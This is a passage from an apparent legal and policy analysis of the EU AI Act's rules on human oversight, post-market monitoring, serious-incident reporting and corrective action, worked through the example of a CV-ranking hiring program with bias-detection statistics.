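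Laux and Ruschemeier also conclude that a recruiter overseeing the program would have to judge fairness by EU discrimination law, which relies less on statistics and more on context. The developer may have tested the program with one statistical measure, such as equal selection rates for men and women. The recruiter may therefore have to override a program that works exactly as documented, and the developer's training material may not explain when to do so.

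The stop function suits machinery better than hiring. A robot arm that halts can do no more damage, but stopping a CV-ranking program leaves earlier rejections in place. The developer has to work out what a "safe state" means for its product. For hiring, it could mean holding back every rejection the employer has not yet sent.

Oversight also affects the Article 9 calculation. Suppose a developer expects ten unfair rankings in every thousand and assumes that recruiters will catch nine of them. The developer would record a residual risk of one in a thousand and might find that acceptable. If recruiters catch only one of the ten, the actual residual risk is nine in a thousand.

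### Two people for face recognition, no test for other systems

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force that scans faces at a railway station may therefore be exempt, even though mistakes by police are among the most serious.

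Even where it applies, the rule sets how many people must confirm a match but not how accurate they must be. If each reviewer would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and the two work independently, 4% get past both. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 20%. The word "separately" suggests that the two should not influence each other, but the Act does not specify whether the second may see the first one's answer. The contents list of the draft oversight standard, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes a clause on mechanisms to keep reviewers independent.

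For other high-risk systems, the Act sets no number of reviewers, no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that overseers must catch. An employer could give one recruiter 400 ranked CVs to approve in a morning, and an inspector who thought this inadequate could rely only on general words such as "effectively" and "support".

### Experiments with human overseers

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, ran the largest experiment on this question in hiring and lending. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would pay back. They trained models on the results to predict how well each person would do. Next, 1,411 human resources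 and banking professionals each made twelve choices, each between two of these people, as if hiring or lending. They earned money according to how the person they picked in one of those choices had performed.

Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the generic model's group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This group still followed its model's recommendations as readily as the other group followed the fair model's, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and participants overrode the fair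 model's recommendations to suit such preferences.

The participants chose between short profiles for small payments, and a recruiter who meets applicants and answers for the choice may take more care. But the participants had been warned about the risk of discrimination, and in a real office that warning might be a line in the instructions. The warning was not enough. We cannot tell from the experiment whether it helped a little, because every user of the generic model received it. In follow-up sessions with thirteen volunteers, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

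Training would help some of these people more than others. The European Commission's summary of the study distinguishes softer measures, which help well-intentioned users, from hard ones, which restrict badly intentioned use. A recruiter who overrides a fair program to hire compatriots, for example, doesn't need training in how the override works. Article 9 may oblige the developer to plan for such a recruiter, depending on whether design could reasonably reduce the risk, for instance by requiring a written reason for each override.

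Older studies found that people can rely on algorithms too much or too little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make participants' decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. It also cites research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Stevenson (2018), by contrast, found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their earlier practice. Practice does not necessarily correct over-reliance. In an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, researchers report finding that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when told how the algorithm worked. They also acknowledge successes, such as child welfare experts in the UK who corrected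 an algorithm's wrong advice.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, is also more encouraging. It scored the gender fairness of the candidates that recruiters viewed, clicked on and contacted, with higher scores meaning fairer results. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. The score rose to 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them, though recruiters who searched by hand without the AI reached 0.813. The fairest results came from the manual searches that recruiters made after looking at the recommendations.

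This is compatible with the Joint Research Centre's result. One study looked at whole pools of candidates and the other at forced choices between two people. Recruiters who can search further can correct a one-sided list, which the experiment did not allow. The design of the task may matter as much as the overseer. If so, a developer cannot assume that recruiters will catch most errors just because the program lets them, and would have to test its own setup with its own kind of user.

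### Measuring oversight or leaving it open

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. One is for an auditor to use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. This is easy to do, but in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, every professional who used the generic model had been warned about discrimination and could override the model, and this did not prevent the discrimination. The other way is to observe people overseeing the system for a set period and record which faulty outputs they detect and whether they override them correctly.

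Such a test would have to count needless overrides as well as missed errors. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations to accept or reject applicants, and 50 are wrong. A recruiter who catches 60% of the errors but also overturns 10% of the sound recommendations corrects 30 mistakes and makes 95 new ones. The number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 115. If the company reported only how many errors its overseers caught, the recruiter's review would appear to have improved the decisions.

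The Act arguably already requires some test of this kind. Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure that the system complies with all the requirements in its section of the Act, including Article 14, and Article 9(8) calls for metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. A provider that never checks whether people can oversee its system "effectively" has arguably not tested for compliance. But the provider chooses the metric, and could measure whether the override button responds within a second without measuring whether anyone presses it at the right time.

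The case for leaving the duty flexible rests partly on cost. Langer and colleagues note that good tests require expertise in psychology and user research, often several studies, and perhaps repetition after each update or change of staff. A small developer may be unable to afford this, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. Some tasks also lack correct answers to test against. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, uses the example of a hiring system that scores video interviews. The outcomes it lists for the task are time-to-hire and later job performance, but employers can observe job performance only for the applicants they hired. A lending case study by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, found human judgement most valuable in ambiguous cases, which are the hardest to mark right or wrong.

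A fixed test could also become outdated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the usual models of oversight assume that a program gives a person one output to consider. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps in the time a person needs to check one, so its overseer might review samples or respond to alarms instead. A mandatory test written for CV rankings would not measure how well the overseer does this.

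These are good reasons not to set one pass mark for all systems, but weaker reasons not to measure at all. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could later defend whatever it did as the best possible option. A provider could be allowed to choose its own test but required to publish the method and result in the instructions for use, where Article 13 already requires it to describe the oversight measures. An employer could then see that recruiters in the provider's trial caught, say, a third of the planted errors, and plan its staffing accordingly.

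The Act does not require testing for automation bias, and the documents that might require it are unfinished. The draft oversight standard has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias", and the German comment period on the draft ended on 7 October 2026. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published practical recommendations on oversight for use until such standards are approved. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 covered only which systems are high-risk and left the obligations themselves to later guidance (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

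## Monitoring systems in use

A recruiter who oversees a CV-ranking program sees one applicant at a time and is unlikely to notice a decline in its performance spread over thousands of applicants. Article 72 of the AI Act makes the provider responsible for post-market monitoring, which is meant to find such declines. The Act's definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers everything a provider does to collect and review experience from the use of its systems in order to find out whether it must act at once to correct or prevent a problem.

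### From the plan to the finding

The consolidated text of *Article 72* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site requires the provider to write a monitoring plan. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so it must exist before the first sale. The provider must then collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether the system still meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. This monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

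*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (May 2026) notes that little is known about the plan beyond its scope and some general recommendations. This is true of the text, but a careful reading narrows some of the gaps.

Article 72 specifies no metrics. It requires "relevant" data on "performance", and the data must allow the provider to evaluate compliance with Section 2, which covers accuracy, human oversight and risks to fundamental rights. Recording only the share of time the program is online would therefore not be enough. A provider can choose metrics by working out what data would reveal a breach of each requirement. For the CV-ranking program, shortlisting rates by age and sex could reveal discrimination, and the rate at which recruiters override the program could reveal weak oversight. The provider still has to choose the formulas. If it compares average scores, two groups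 may look equal even though one rarely reaches the shortlist, because only the highest scorers are shortlisted.

Accuracy is harder to monitor. The figure in the technical file came from test data with known answers, but in use nobody learns whether a rejected applicant should have been accepted. The problem is milder in hospitals, where a biopsy soon shows whether a flagged tumour was real, though a missed one may take a year or more to surface. In both cases the provider has to use substitutes for at least some of the answers, such as shifts in the distribution of scores or monthly results on a set of test cases. The article does not specify which substitutes are good enough.

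Article 72 of the EU AI Act does not specify how often providers must review their monitoring data. It requires them to evaluate "continuous compliance", but "continuous" describes the compliance rather than the checking, so a provider that reviews its data once a year can claim to be evaluating whether the system complied all year. The requirement to collect and analyse data "actively and systematically" excludes a provider that merely waits for complaints, but arguably allows a yearly review under a written procedure. The best argument against yearly review is that the Act defines post-market monitoring as serving to identify any need for immediate action, which a provider that looks once a year can hardly do.

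There is also no threshold at which a change in the data obliges the provider to act. Article 9(8) requires a provider to test its system against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, but Article 72 has no such rule for monitoring. If one group's shortlisting rate falls from 20% to 16%, the provider may decide only then whether the fall matters, when a correction would cost it money. EU discrimination law sets no ratio for judging such differences. Under an old American rule of thumb, a selection rate is suspect when it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. A provider that applied the same ratio to this fall would take no action, because 16% is exactly four-fifths of 20%.

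### Interaction with other AI systems

The provider must also analyse, "where relevant", how its system interacts with other AI systems. The article does not define when this is relevant, and it gives the provider no access to the other systems.

Suppose the CV-ranking program shortlists 20% of younger applicants and 18% of older ones. The employer then uses another company's program to score video interviews, and it passes 50% of the shortlisted younger applicants and 45% of the older ones. Overall, 10% of younger applicants pass both programs, compared with 8.1% of older ones. Each program passes older applicants at nine-tenths of the rate for younger ones, but the two together pass them at about eight-tenths. Only the employer has both sets of figures, and the first provider may not know that the second program exists.

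Many applicants write their CVs with a language model, and a ranking program may come to score one model's style higher than another's, or higher than plain human writing. The provider has no contract with the companies behind those models, but it can test for this effect by having several popular models rewrite a few hundred CVs and comparing the scores. It could also decide that such effects are not "relevant" and do nothing, and an inspector would then have to argue about what that word means.

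### Returning findings to risk management

Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring data, but Article 72 does not mention Article 9 or explain how monitoring findings should enter risk management. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* includes a questionnaire for developers that covers which mechanisms feed monitoring results back into risk management and trigger corrective action where necessary. It also covers how developers use feedback from deployers, users and incident reports. Answering these questions before launch could help a developer of hiring software, but the Act does not specify what counts as a good answer.

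The main gap is how soon a provider must act on monitoring results. A provider could record a falling shortlisting rate in January and not consider it until its annual risk review in December without missing a deadline in Article 9 or Article 72. The separate duties to correct faults and report serious incidents may require it to act sooner, but only if somebody in the company recognises that the January figure triggers them. A provider would close this gap at almost no cost by specifying in its plan who receives each result and how many days that person has to decide on it.

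### Data that deployers "may" supply

Article 72 requires the provider to collect data actively, but it mentions only data that deployers "may" provide or that the provider "may" collect from other sources. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal powers to halt AI agents, quotes Article 26(5), which requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use and, "where relevant", to inform the provider in accordance with Article 72. However, Article 72 does not list what deployers should send or oblige them to send anything.

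Under a stricter duty in Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to consider that the system presents a risk, or that has identified a serious incident, must inform the provider, among others, without waiting for a request. But this helps only with problems that a single employer can see.

A provider that runs the program on its own servers has a much easier task because it already holds the scores and shortlists, though it may not know whom the employer interviewed or hired. A provider whose customers install the program themselves has none of this data and can obtain figures in two ways. It can request them in the instructions for use, which deployers must follow. However, the deployer's duty is to use the system in accordance with the instructions, and sending monthly figures to the developer may not count as use. Making the figures a condition of the contract is safer, but a developer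 with ten staff may find it hard to impose such a clause on a large bank, and a competitor could advertise that it asks for no data.

### Data protection, trade secrets and police data

Providers must still follow EU data protection law when they monitor systems under Article 72. Article 2(7), in the version that the European Union adopted in July 2026, confirms that this law applies to personal data processed under the Act. A provider that hosts the CV-ranking program usually handles applicants' data on the employers' behalf. Using that data to monitor the program for the provider's own compliance is a further purpose that needs a separate legal ground. The provider can argue that Article 72 imposes a legal obligation, which is one of the recognised grounds. However, the article does not specify which data the obligation covers, which weakens the argument and means that the provider has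 to show why it needs each field.

Ethnic origin, health and religion are special categories of personal data, subject to stricter rules than ordinary personal data such as age and sex. Article 4a(1) permits the provider to process special-category data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias under Article 10, which concerns the data sets used to train, validate and test a system. It is unclear whether this permission extends to monitoring a finished program in use. The provider could argue that it does, because Article 72 requires it to evaluate continuing compliance with all of Section 2, including Article 10. Article 4a(2) is broader and does not mention Article 10, but for high-risk systems it covers only deployers. An employer, as a deployer, may therefore have a clearer right than the provider to check the program for ethnic bias in use, although it has far less data.

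The conditions make it difficult to pool data. Under both paragraphs, the sensitive data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". Read literally, this means forty employers could each examine their own applicants by ethnic origin, but none could send the records to the provider. The company must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, so it cannot keep records for many years to look for slow trends.

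The provider could get round this problem by comparing groups using totals instead of individual records, though the Act does not mention this option. To compare two groups, each employer could send four totals a month: the number of applicants and the number shortlisted in each group. Totals are normally not personal data unless they are so small that someone could recognise an individual in them, which could happen at an employer with three applicants from a minority. A sentence endorsing this method in the Commission's guidance would probably improve monitoring more than a long list of metrics.

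Totals can still be commercially sensitive, because a provider that serves competing employers would learn from them which employers are expanding and which have stopped hiring. Article 72 contains no rule on trade secrets, and the Act's article on confidentiality mainly binds the authorities and assessment bodies, so the parties have to protect themselves by contract. The provider also has secrets to protect, since a list of the patterns it watches would show customers and rivals where it expects its model to fail.

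The Act goes further for police forces and removes some data from the duty. The provider's obligation "shall not cover sensitive operational data of deployers which are law-enforcement authorities". That term covers only data about criminal investigations and prosecutions whose disclosure could jeopardise proceedings. A company that sells face recognition to a police force might therefore not learn, while a case is open, that a match led officers to the wrong person. A provider could still ask for other police data, such as the number of matches that officers rejected at a railway station last month, which would rarely endanger a prosecution. But the police hold the data and will in practice decide what is sensitive, and Article 72 contains no procedure for challenging them.

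### One fault and two monitoring plans

How much the undefined steps matter depends on how quickly different plans would find the same fault. Suppose the CV-ranking program shortlists 20% of applicants in each of two groups of equal size. After an update, the rate for one group falls to 16%. The provider compares the two groups and wants to limit the risk of a false alarm to 5% and to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size (its "power"). A standard formula gives the number of applicants it needs in each group:

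(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) ÷ (0.20 − 0.16)² = 7.84 × 0.2944 ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 1,440

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance. The last term is the gap squared, so finding a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many applicants.

Two providers sell the program to the same forty employers, each of which has 100 applicants per group a month. One provider's monitoring plan relies on figures from a single employer that has agreed to share them, while the other's pools figures from all forty.

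| | One employer's data | Data from forty employers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants per group per month | 100 | 4,000 |
| Time to reach 1,440 per group | 14.4 months | 0.36 months, or about 11 days |
| Applicants missing from shortlists at all forty employers by then | About 2,300 | About 60 |

The last row assumes that the fall is unrelated to the applicants' merits. Four in every hundred members of the affected group then miss a place they would have had before the update. At 4,000 applicants a month, that is 160 people.

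Both providers could claim that their plan satisfies Article 72, since each collects data from deployers, documents and analyses them by a fixed procedure, and continues throughout the program's life. The first provider could add that its plan is proportionate, because its other customers refused to share data and the law did not oblige them to. An authority could reasonably reply that the data must "allow" the provider to evaluate compliance, and that with 100 applicants a month, evaluating a gap of this size takes more than a year of data. It could also reply that if the provider hosts the program itself, it already has most of the figures for all forty employers. Neither reply rests on a number in the Act, so the first provider would have a fair chance of defending its plan in court.

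The provider might instead ask each employer to run the test every month and report any significant result. An employer with 100 applicants per group has about an 11% chance of detecting the gap in a given month. Across forty such employers, about four would report a gap that disadvantages the affected group, compared with about one by chance alone. The provider could notice this excess by counting the reports, but it could dismiss them all as chance if it treated each one as a separate complaint.

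### False alarms, mixed data and repeated CVs

The second provider's plan is better, but it can produce many false alarms. If a provider tests a fresh batch of data every month at the 5% level, it has about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within fourteen months, even when nothing is wrong. If it tests forty employers separately, it can expect two false alarms every month. It can demand stronger evidence from each test, but it would then take longer to detect a real problem. Dividing the 5% among the forty tests would raise the number of applicants needed from 1,440 to just over 3,000 per group, which would take thirty months to reach at one employer. Statisticians have better methods for data that arrive continuously, which set the total risk of false alarms in advance and spread it over time. Article 72 does not require any of these methods, so a provider whose system raises too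 many alarms can also decide to ignore the alarms.

Pooling results across employers can make a fair program look seriously biased. Suppose a supermarket shortlists 40% of its applicants and a law firm 10%, and neither treats older applicants differently. The supermarket has 300 younger and 100 older applicants, and the law firm has 100 younger and 300 older ones. Across both employers, 130 of the 400 younger applicants (32.5%) are shortlisted, compared with 70 of the 400 older ones (17.5%). With other mixes of applicants, pooling can hide a real bias. The provider therefore has to compare the groups within each employer before combining the differences, so employers must send separate totals.

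Errors in the group labels make a gap slower to detect. Few CVs state the applicant's age, so a provider may infer it from the year of graduation. If it puts 10% of each group into the wrong one, the measured gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2, and the number of applicants needed to detect it rises to about 2,260 per group. The single employer would then take almost 23 months to reach that number.

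A provider can detect a fault caused by an update much faster, without waiting for new applicants. Before release, it runs the old and new versions on the same CVs and counts the people whose result changes. In the simplest case, the update removes 4% of one group from the shortlist and adds nobody. About 200 CVs from that group are then enough for an 80% chance of detecting the change, because the applicants are identical and only the program differs. Real updates move people in both directions, so the provider would need more CVs, but it could finish in an afternoon. It would need either old CVs, which data protection law may require it to delete, or invented ones that resemble them.

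Comparing two versions of the program on last year's CVs cannot detect a decline caused by changes in the applicants. If older people start to describe their careers in a new vocabulary and an unchanged program marks them down for it, the results on last year's CVs will stay the same. A sound plan therefore includes a test at every update and a slower comparison between updates that covers new applications. Article 72 does not prescribe either check.

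The test result is a reason to investigate, but none of these figures proves discrimination. A lower shortlisting rate may reflect a change in who applies, for instance after an employer advertises to people without the necessary qualifications. A plan should specify who investigates and what that person checks first.

### Proposals and current practice

There is little evidence on how providers of high-risk systems monitor them today. On the most likely reading, no provider needs an Article 72 plan until the high-risk rules apply. The plans will then be confidential. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied a start-up whose logging tool is a form of monitoring, but it helps only with faults that a customer notices. It does not help with faults that only rejected applicants notice, because they are not customers.

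Research in this area consists largely of proposals. *ARC-2* (2026) sets out what it calls an operational specification of Article 72 for autonomous robots. It covers four things: what to measure, which changes should trigger a response, how a robot can switch safely to another state while moving, and how to document compliance. The first two correspond to the metrics and thresholds that Article 72 lacks. *ARC-2* argues that robot operators need a way to implement existing duties, not an additional layer of governance, and that the delay under the Digital Omnibus leaves those duties in place.

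The proposal shows that triggers can be written in advance for at least one type of system. It is weaker evidence that the approach would suit hiring software, because a robot's stopping distance has a correct value that an engineer can measure, whereas the right shortlisting rate for a group of applicants is open to dispute. *ARC-2* also addresses the operators of robots, while Article 72 binds the provider, which may be a different company and may have to ask the operator for every measurement.

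Discussions of office software pay too little attention to safe transition. A provider that finds a fault in a CV-ranking program can return to the previous version within minutes if it kept that version and knows it doesn't have the fault. If the provider has since trained the program further on the employers' own decisions, customers may lose something when it goes back, and the provider will hesitate. A plan could settle in advance who may order the return and on what evidence.

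### The template that became voluntary

The 2024 version of the Act left many of these gaps for the Commission to fill. By 2 February 2026, the Commission had to adopt an implementing act, a binding measure that member states' representatives vote on in committee. It was to contain a template for the monitoring plan and a list of the plan's required elements. The Commission missed the deadline, and it asked lawmakers in its Digital Omnibus proposal to remove the obligation. The European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a working document from the final negotiations, sets the competing versions side by side.

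| Version | What the Commission must issue | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act as adopted in 2024 | Binding template and list of elements | 2 February 2026 |
| Commission's proposal | Guidance | None |
| Parliament's position | Guidance with a template that lists the elements to include | 2 February 2027 |
| Council's position | Guidance | 2 September 2027 |
| Digital Omnibus as adopted | Guidance with a template | 2 September 2027 |

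The adopted law provides for the template Parliament wanted and the later date the Council wanted. Recital 41 describes the template as voluntary and explains the change. Lawmakers wanted the Commission to set uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and wanted providers to have the flexibility to build a monitoring system "tailored to their organisation". The recital also recognises that providers need clarity about their duty, which is why the Commission must issue the guidance.

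In the comments from 21 member states collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), France objected to the change and asked to delete the whole recital, which also covered two other implementing acts. It argued that these acts give member states a direct role in decisions whose practical and budgetary consequences fall mostly on them. It added that involving national governments early would serve the proposal's own aim of simplification by reducing conflicting interpretations and later revisions. The final text partly meets this objection, because the Commission must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, on which the member states sit. But the Board's opinion concerns guidance, which does not bind providers or courts.

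Other criticism concerned the proposal as a whole, so it carries less weight on the monitoring plan than France's objection does. In January 2026, the EU's two data protection bodies supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply but insisted that simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The European Parliament's research service warned that simplification could upset the fragile compromise behind the original Act (EPRS, 2026).

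There is a strong case for flexibility in how providers organise monitoring. A company with five engineers should not have to fill in the same chart of responsibilities as one with five thousand, and a tumour scanner needs different metrics from a CV-ranking program. The case is much weaker for flexibility in the information that lets an outsider judge a plan. A binding template could have let every provider choose its metrics but required each to state the smallest gap its plan can detect and how long that would take. The first provider in the example would have had to write "four percentage points, after fourteen months", and an inspector would have seen the problem at once. The Commission never adopted a binding template, so it is unknown whether one would have included this requirement. It might have been a list of headings that both providers could have completed just as easily.

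The template may also be less voluntary for some companies than recital 41 suggests. Under Article 72(4), makers of products such as medical devices may integrate the Act's monitoring into an existing plan under their sector's law, if the result protects people equally well. Financial institutions have the same option for systems that score credit or price life and health insurance. The article provides for this integration "using the template", and the word "voluntary" appears only in the recital. A bank that wants a single combined plan may therefore have to use the template, while the developer of a CV-ranking program can ignore it.

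In late November 2026, the AI Act Service Desk still listed 2 September 2027 as the date for both the monitoring guidance and the template, and the Commission appears to have published no draft of either. It has moved faster on incident reports, releasing draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. If the Commission takes until September 2027 to publish the monitoring guidance, the developer of a CV-ranking program will receive it three months before the rules apply, instead of the six months allowed under the 2024 timetable. The developer needs customers' agreement to share data well before then, and contracts it signs in 2026 may still be running in 2028.

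## Reporting serious incidents and correcting faults

A provider that finds a fault through monitoring may have two separate duties. Article 73 of the AI Act requires it to report serious incidents to a public authority, a duty that applies only after harm has occurred. Article 20 requires it to correct a system that does not comply with the Act, whether or not anyone has been harmed. On the most likely reading of the dates, the maker of a CV-ranking program has neither duty before December 2027.

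### The four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

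The Act does not specify how bad "serious" harm must be. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes thresholds. Harm to health would be serious if, for example, it put someone in hospital. Damage to property would have to make the property unusable for its purpose and exceed 5% of its purchase price. A disruption would be irreversible if, say, it destroyed equipment that takes years to replace, so a three-day power cut that engineers fully repair would probably not count.

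The third kind of harm matters most for hiring software, and it is the only one the Act does not qualify with the word "serious".

### From awareness to the authority's response

The AI Act's *Article 73* requires the provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, mere suspicion of a link is enough. The article also sets outer limits, which run from awareness of the incident:

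| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

It is not entirely clear whose awareness starts the 15-day deadline, because the article refers to the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer". Suppose an employer discovers on 1 March that the program has excluded people because of their ethnicity, and tells the developer on 10 March. The developer has until 25 March if its own awareness counts, but only until 16 March if the employer's does. The European Commission's draft counts the 15 days from the provider's awareness. It would also shorten the gap between the two dates, because the deployer must inform the provider "immediately", which under the draft would mean within 24 hours. If the provider does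 not answer within another 24 hours, for example because a small developer does not check its email over a weekend, the deployer would have to report in its place.

The report goes to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred, so a developer with affected customers in six countries may have to file six reports. Under EU cybersecurity law, by contrast, manufacturers of digital products have used a single platform since September 2026 to reach all the relevant national security teams, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. They send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, for severe incidents, a final report within a month of that notification. Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report but sets no date for the complete one.

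After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, which can include a withdrawal or recall. It may have to decide from an incomplete report. It must also notify the Commission and, if the incident involves fundamental rights, the national bodies that protect them, such as an equality body.

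The European Union's Digital Omnibus created a different reporting rule for systems that the AI Office supervises. Their providers report to the AI Office, which forwards the information to the authority in the provider's home country. If an Irish provider's system harms applicants in Poland, the new rule does not require the AI Office to tell the Polish market surveillance authority.

### Preserving evidence while stopping the harm

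The provider must inform the authorities before performing any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Read literally, this rule restricts investigations but not repairs. The European Commission's draft extends it to any change that could impair the assessment, including software updates, new settings, overwritten training data and modified log files.

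On that reading, a provider must inform the authority before it replaces a faulty CV-ranking program with an earlier version. This need not conflict with the duty to correct faults immediately, because the provider does not need the authority's permission and could restore the old version five minutes after sending a message. A careful provider would first save the faulty model, its settings and its logs, so that an investigator could run the affected CVs through it again. Neither the article nor the draft expressly requires such a copy.

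A program that automatically retrains every night may have overwritten the faulty version weeks before anyone noticed the harm. Article 73 cannot prevent this, because nobody knew at the time that there was anything to preserve. Once the provider has reported an incident, it would have to give notice of further retraining under the Commission's reading, but probably not under the literal one.

### Corrective action under Article 20

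Article 20 applies when a provider considers, or "has reason to consider", that its system does not comply with the Act. The provider must then immediately make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers, the importers and its authorised representative, who acts for a non-EU provider within the EU.

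If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem. It must immediately inform the market surveillance authority and any outside body that certified the system. This duty applies even if no harm has occurred, so a provider may have to report a dangerous fault under Article 20 that is not yet a serious incident under Article 73. The draft guidance does not discuss this overlap.

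Ignoring monitoring results protects a provider less under Article 20 than under Article 73. A provider that never opens them may not be "aware" of an incident under Article 73, but it may still have "reason to consider" that its program is non-compliant under Article 20, because the results were on its own servers.

Article 20 does not include the people a system assessed among those the provider must inform. A job applicant whom the program wrongly rejected in March may never learn that the provider corrected the fault in April, and the correction does not reopen the employer's decision. A provider with good logs could tell each employer which applications the faulty version handled, but the article does not expressly require this.

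Article 20 does not specify how to choose between repairing a system and withdrawing it, or how soon "immediately" is. The Commission's required guidelines on the high-risk rules need not cover the article. The European Union's Omnibus allows the Commission to limit Article 20 for products under Section A of Annex I where the product's own legislation protects people at least as well. The Commission must adopt the measures setting these limits by 2 August 2027. This power does not extend to Article 73.

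### The unfinished guidance

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published its draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Interoperable Europe, a Commission portal, lists incident reporting among the subjects on which the Commission planned to develop guidance in 2026. In its summary of the draft, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version appears to exist as of early December 2026.

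The law has changed since the draft was written. The draft tells all providers of high-risk systems to report to national authorities, but some must now report to the AI Office. It also gives machinery as an example of a product that falls under Article 73. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, lawmakers have since moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, to which Article 73 does not apply. The final version would need to correct both points even if it kept every interpretation in the draft.

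Little is publicly known about how respondents answered the European Commission's consultation on incident reporting. The questionnaire, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, asked about the definitions, practical cases, overlaps with other reporting rules and the template. Respondents who disagreed with an example of a malfunction had 500 characters to explain why. The Commission planned to summarise the answers in aggregate, without quoting anyone directly.

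Law firms' comments indicate companies' concerns, although they are not consultation responses. DLA Piper (2025) reported "broad industry criticism" of undefined and vague terms in the Act's definition, which confused companies trying to build reporting procedures.

The template has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the firm act legal, points out that the template has no clear field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final. The omission is odd because Article 73 allows an incomplete report followed by a complete one, but it would be easy to fix. The rules are also easy to confuse. The firm's own list of deadlines includes a five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches and a final report within 60 days, neither of which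 is in Article 73. Both resemble periods in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, whose providers have separate reporting duties.

### A single refused loan

The European Commission's draft treats an incident as a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without it. This applies even when a human decision comes between the incident and the harm. The draft's examples of indirect causation include a doctor who relies on a faulty analysis of a scan and a person who is denied a loan because a program wrongly flagged them as unreliable.

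This settles only whether the program caused the refusal. The refusal must also involve one of the four kinds of harm, and the only plausible one is a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and the bank used data about the wrong person. Read literally, Article 3(49) may therefore make this one mistake a serious incident.

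The draft avoids that result by making a breach reportable only if it significantly interferes with fundamental rights "on a large scale". On this reading, nobody has to report the woman's case, but providers would have to report a program that turned down people from certain neighbourhoods.

The Commission's legal argument for this limit is weak. It reasons that the breach must be grave because only serious incidents are reportable, but under Article 3(49) an incident is serious if it leads to a breach of this kind. The article uses the word "serious" for the other three kinds of harm but not for this one. By contrast, the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident requires a "serious" violation or breach, as the draft's own footnote shows.

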